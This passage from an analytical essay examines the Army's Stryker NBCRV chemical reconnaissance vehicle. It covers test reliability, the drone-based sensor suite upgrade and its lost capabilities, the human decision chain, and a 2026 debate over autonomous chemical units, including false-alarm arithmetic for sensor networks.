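| Hours between mission failures, sensors | 79 | 158 |
| Miles between mission failures, vehicle | 243 | 902 |

Assuming a constant failure rate, the reliability figures in DOT&E's *Stryker NBCRV* imply that one vehicle's sensors had a 40% chance of lasting a 72-hour mission in 2006 and a 63% chance in 2010. Even in 2010, the chance that all three sets in a platoon would last was only about 25%, so a platoon that relied on redundant sensors would often have had to work without some of them.

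The later verdicts come from DOT&E's report for fiscal 2011. The vehicle worked on roads because its sampling wheels stayed on the surface, which they could not do on rough ground. It failed at watching an area because of "poor performance in detecting chemical warfare agents". The report doesn't explain why the 2006 test had the opposite result. It also gives no hit rate or false alarm rate, so a reader can't tell whether the detectors missed agents because their sensitivity was poor or because their threshold was too high.

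Before these results were available, the Army had raised its planned purchase from 39 vehicles to 355, and in December 2007 the Pentagon had authorised 95 more, according to DOT&E's *Stryker* report for fiscal 2008, in which DOT&E still judged the vehicle unreliable. Engineers had fixed most of the main vehicle faults by the following year, but DOT&E's *M1135 Stryker Nuclear, Biological, and Chemical Reconnaissance Vehicle (NBCRV)* reports that sensors and communications were still failing.

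### An upgrade for sensing at a distance

The original Stryker had to drive into a contaminated area to examine it. In late 2018 the Army began work on a sensor upgrade that would let the crew stay outside. JPEO-CBRND's *Collaboration Made NBCRV's Sensor Suite Upgrade Possible* (2019), from the Pentagon office that buys CBRN defence equipment, describes how the team built six prototypes in 150 days.

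The upgrade works in steps, which are clearest for biological agents. A sensor on the vehicle scans for aerosol clouds (fine particles or droplets in the air) that could contain an agent. Detecting a cloud doesn't establish that it contains one. *Sensor Suite Upgrade Reaches New Heights* (Zierow, 2024) reports that a crew member called the surveyor then launches a drone from the back of the vehicle and gives it points to fly to. The drone flies through the suspected hazard several times to collect a sample, and its sensor tests for an agent. Soldiers can later identify the sample's contents with other equipment.

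The drone is a better second check than the Fox's spectrum because it can follow a cloud that is moving away. It also tests for something different from the first sensor, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake. But a negative result is only as reliable as the sample, and a drone that flew through the thin edge of a cloud might find nothing. Weak batteries also limited the drone's flight time in early tests.

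Chemical vapour is harder to check. One sensor detects and identifies it from a distance, and another does so only when the vapour reaches the vehicle. According to public descriptions, the drone carries a biological sensor, so confirming the first chemical sensor's reading with the second would mean driving the vehicle into the vapour. DOT&E's *Stryker Nuclear Biological Chemical Reconnaissance Vehicle (NBCRV) Sensor Suite Upgrade (SSU)*, written in 2022, describes a towed unmanned ground vehicle that was part of the original plan. It had the same sensors as the Stryker and could have gone into the vapour without a crew. DOT&E's later descriptions of the upgrade mention the drones but not the ground vehicle.

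For radiation, one detector warns the people inside the vehicle and another locates sources from a distance.

### What the upgrade could no longer do

The 2022 report also lists three abilities the crew lost in the upgrade: detecting chemical agents on road surfaces, collecting samples without leaving the protected vehicle, and placing physical markers around contaminated ground.

Finding liquid agent on the ground had been the Fox's main purpose and the original Stryker's one clear success. The Army planned a new surface detector but dropped it after it performed poorly in tests with real agents and harmless substitutes. Without it, the lack of an alarm from the new Stryker is no evidence that a road is free of liquid agent. A commander used to the old Stryker could easily assume the road is clear, because the new vehicle is also a Stryker and drives the same roads.

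Without the markers, the crew can still mark a contaminated area on the Army's digital map, but soldiers on foot, allies with different mapping systems and civilians may not see the warning. A sign on a stake needs no battery or password, and anyone who comes along later can see it.

### What the crew sees and who decides

The crew controls the sensors and the drones from a single application. According to JPEO-CBRND, the software flies the drone automatically and turns the sensors' data into information for the crew and their superiors. JPEO-CBRND gives no rule for combining the sensors' results, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether agreement between two sensors raises the reported likelihood or whether each sensor gives its own alarm. The public accounts don't mention percentages or graded alarms.

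*Stryking a Path Forward with Sensor Suite Upgrades* (Nino, 2025) describes who makes the decisions. The crew operates the equipment and reports to an operations centre, where a CBRN officer analyses the data and advises the commander. The commander then decides whether the crew should put on protective gear and whether to continue or change route. This means a specialist interprets the machine's findings before the commander, who knows the mission, weighs the consequences of acting on them.

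The upgrade is supposed to allow time for this by detecting hazards from further away. In a wind of 10 miles an hour, a cloud 2 kilometres upwind would reach the vehicle in about seven and a half minutes. In that time the surveyor would have to launch the drone and fly it through the cloud, and the report would have to reach the officer and the commander. The public sources don't give the sensors' range or how long any of these steps takes. If an alarm sounded for nerve agent right outside the vehicle, a crew that waited for the commander's decision could die before it came, so crews presumably have a standing order to mask at once.

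### The 2023 test

Soldiers tested two prototypes in September 2023. *Soldiers test new Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Recon Stryker vehicle* (Smith, 2023) describes a four-day trial with 16 targets at Yakima in Washington State. The Army used harmless substitutes for real agents. Soldiers also used a hand-held test to confirm or rule out biological agents before starting decontamination.

A platoon leader told Smith that the practice had given the platoon confidence in its abilities, but DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* said that the unit had "struggled with some missions" and that many of its difficulties came from poor training. The Army rewrote the training, taught it to another unit and held a follow-up event in September 2024. The programme's own manager led that event, although DOT&E observed it. The Army also fixed faults that had made the system unreliable and tested the fixes in early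 2024.

The public reports leave out nearly everything a commander would want to know about the upgrade's sensors. DOT&E's *FY 2023 Annual Report* has no entry for the vehicle. In the 2024 report, DOT&E said it was still reviewing how well the sensors worked and would issue a full report by mid-2025. The next public entry, DOT&E's *Nuclear Biological Chemical Reconnaissance Vehicle Sensor Suite Upgrade (NBCRV SSU)*, contains no results and does not mention that report. The entries do not include the share of targets the crews detected, the number of false alarms, a measure of crew workload or the effect of the drone's battery life on missions. Soldiers who depend on the sensors need those figures, even though there are good reasons to keep an enemy from learning what the sensors miss.

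Even full results would have left the prototypes' detection and false alarm rates uncertain. A system that misses one threat in ten would still detect all 16 targets in nearly one trial in five. If the prototypes averaged one false alarm a week, they would have a better than even chance of going four days without one. Measuring the false alarm rate requires long periods with no threats present, amid everyday exhaust, dust and smoke.

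DOT&E had also recommended testing the old and new vehicles side by side, but it later accepted that the comparison was no longer valid because one vehicle senses a hazard from inside the hazard area and the other from a distance. That difference is a reason not to compare the sensors directly, but the Army could still have given both vehicles the same mission and measured how soon the commander got a correct report and how many soldiers were exposed.

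### Sensors without a Stryker

In November 2024 the Army gave the manufacturer, Teledyne FLIR, a five-year, $168.3 million contract to begin producing the upgrade, as Mukherjee (2024) reports in *Teledyne to upgrade US Army M1135 Stryker's NBCRV Sensor Suite*. Before that fiscal year ended, the Army had decided to make no new investment in the Stryker after fiscal 2026, which ended this September. It is now developing a sensor suite that would fit any vehicle. According to DOT&E's latest entry, the Army had not chosen a vehicle and was reconsidering which sensors to include. The 2022 plan to restore a surface detector in the upgrade's second version is therefore also in doubt.

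DOT&E stopped overseeing the programme in July 2025 because of the decision on the Stryker. The sensors will go on other vehicles, but their test results may no longer appear in DOT&E's annual reports.

Moving sensors between vehicles also requires more testing. The air in one particular vehicle set off the 2006 alarm, and the same detector might behave differently in another. A false alarm rate measured on a test bench or a Stryker would not be enough for a crew in a different vehicle.

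Drones avoid some of these problems because they carry their sensors away from the vehicle. In June 2026 the Army ordered more than 45 CBRN-detection drone kits from the same company for $11.2 million (Singsit, 2026, *US Army orders over 45 Teledyne CBRN UAS kits in $11.2m deal*), or just under $250,000 a kit. In *Autonomy in Action*, Nino (2025) argues for such machines because hand-held detectors are slow and physically tiring to use, and some places are too dangerous for people or out of their reach.

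In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina also tested unmanned systems for breaching obstacles, which means opening a path through barriers such as minefields. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) lists autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, drone swarms, mine detectors and an anti-drone turret that needed a person's authorisation to act. The article doesn't describe what that person saw before authorising it, or how long they had to decide. These details matter because, as with the convoy supervisors, a person's approval is a safeguard only if they have the information and time to refuse.

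Oliverio's list includes no chemical sensors. The Marines who crossed minefields in 1991 needed help with clearing mines and detecting chemicals at the same time, because their Fox crews could not stop in the cleared lanes to check an alarm. A drone could check the air without holding up the column, but only a trial that combined both tasks would show whether anyone had time to read its report.

### The argument over autonomous chemical units

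Colonel James Harwell proposed rebuilding the Army's chemical units around autonomous equipment in "Forging the Future", published in the November–December 2026 issue of the Army journal *Military Review*. Al Mauroni (2026), who writes a newsletter on weapons of mass destruction, summarised and answered the article on 30 November in *Modernizing the Chemical Corps with Autonomous Capabilities*. He calls Harwell a friend and agrees with half of the proposal.

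Most chemical units now join combat forces only temporarily, and Harwell argues that combat commanders therefore have little experience using them. He would put the units permanently under the corps and divisions they support, so that the two could train together. Mauroni thinks this makes sense but expects it to be difficult, because most chemical units are in the Reserves and National Guard. The Stryker upgrade gives Harwell's argument some support, because its procedure leaves the final decision to a commander who may never have worked with the crew, and because poor training caused many of the problems in the 2023 test.

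The other half would make autonomous systems and AI-based decision aids the units' main equipment. Mauroni quotes the benefits Harwell expects. Machines can stay in contaminated areas for long periods without exposing people. Large numbers of cheap sensors can cover wide areas, and software can combine their results into a fuller picture. Commanders can decide sooner after a detection. Harwell also expects AI to help units emit fewer of the radio signals that an enemy could use to find them.

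Keeping people out of contaminated areas is the strongest of these reasons, and unlike the others, it doesn't depend on the machines being very accurate. Faster decisions are an improvement only if they don't come from skipping the second check. A dense network of sensors also conflicts somewhat with the goal of fewer radio signals, because sensors have to transmit to be useful. If they transmitted only when they detected something, a commander could not tell a clean area from one where the sensors had broken down.

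Using more sensors also produces more false alarms. Suppose a unit places 100 sensors in pairs, and each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm on any day and independently detects 90% of the attacks that reach it. If the unit responds to any alarm, it will have at least one false alarm on 63% of days and detect 99% of attacks that reach a pair. If it responds only when both sensors in a pair agree, those figures fall to about 0.5% and 81%. Joint false alarms would be more common if smoke drifted over both sensors in a pair.

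Mauroni mainly objects that Harwell has not shown how serious the chemical threat to American forces is. Harwell mentions an AI model that identified more than 2,000 new toxic substances at least as potent as the nerve agent VX. Mauroni replies that this hardly indicates what troops would face in a large war. A list of possible poisons doesn't show that an enemy can make them or would use them. He also warns that Army leaders who think chemical defence is irrelevant will see no reason for such a radical change.

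Harwell needs an estimate of the threat to win the budget argument, and the soldiers would need one to interpret the alarms. If an attack reached one of the 50 pairs on one day in 1,000, only about one alarm day in 640 would involve a real attack under the any-alarm rule, compared with about one in seven if both sensors had to agree.
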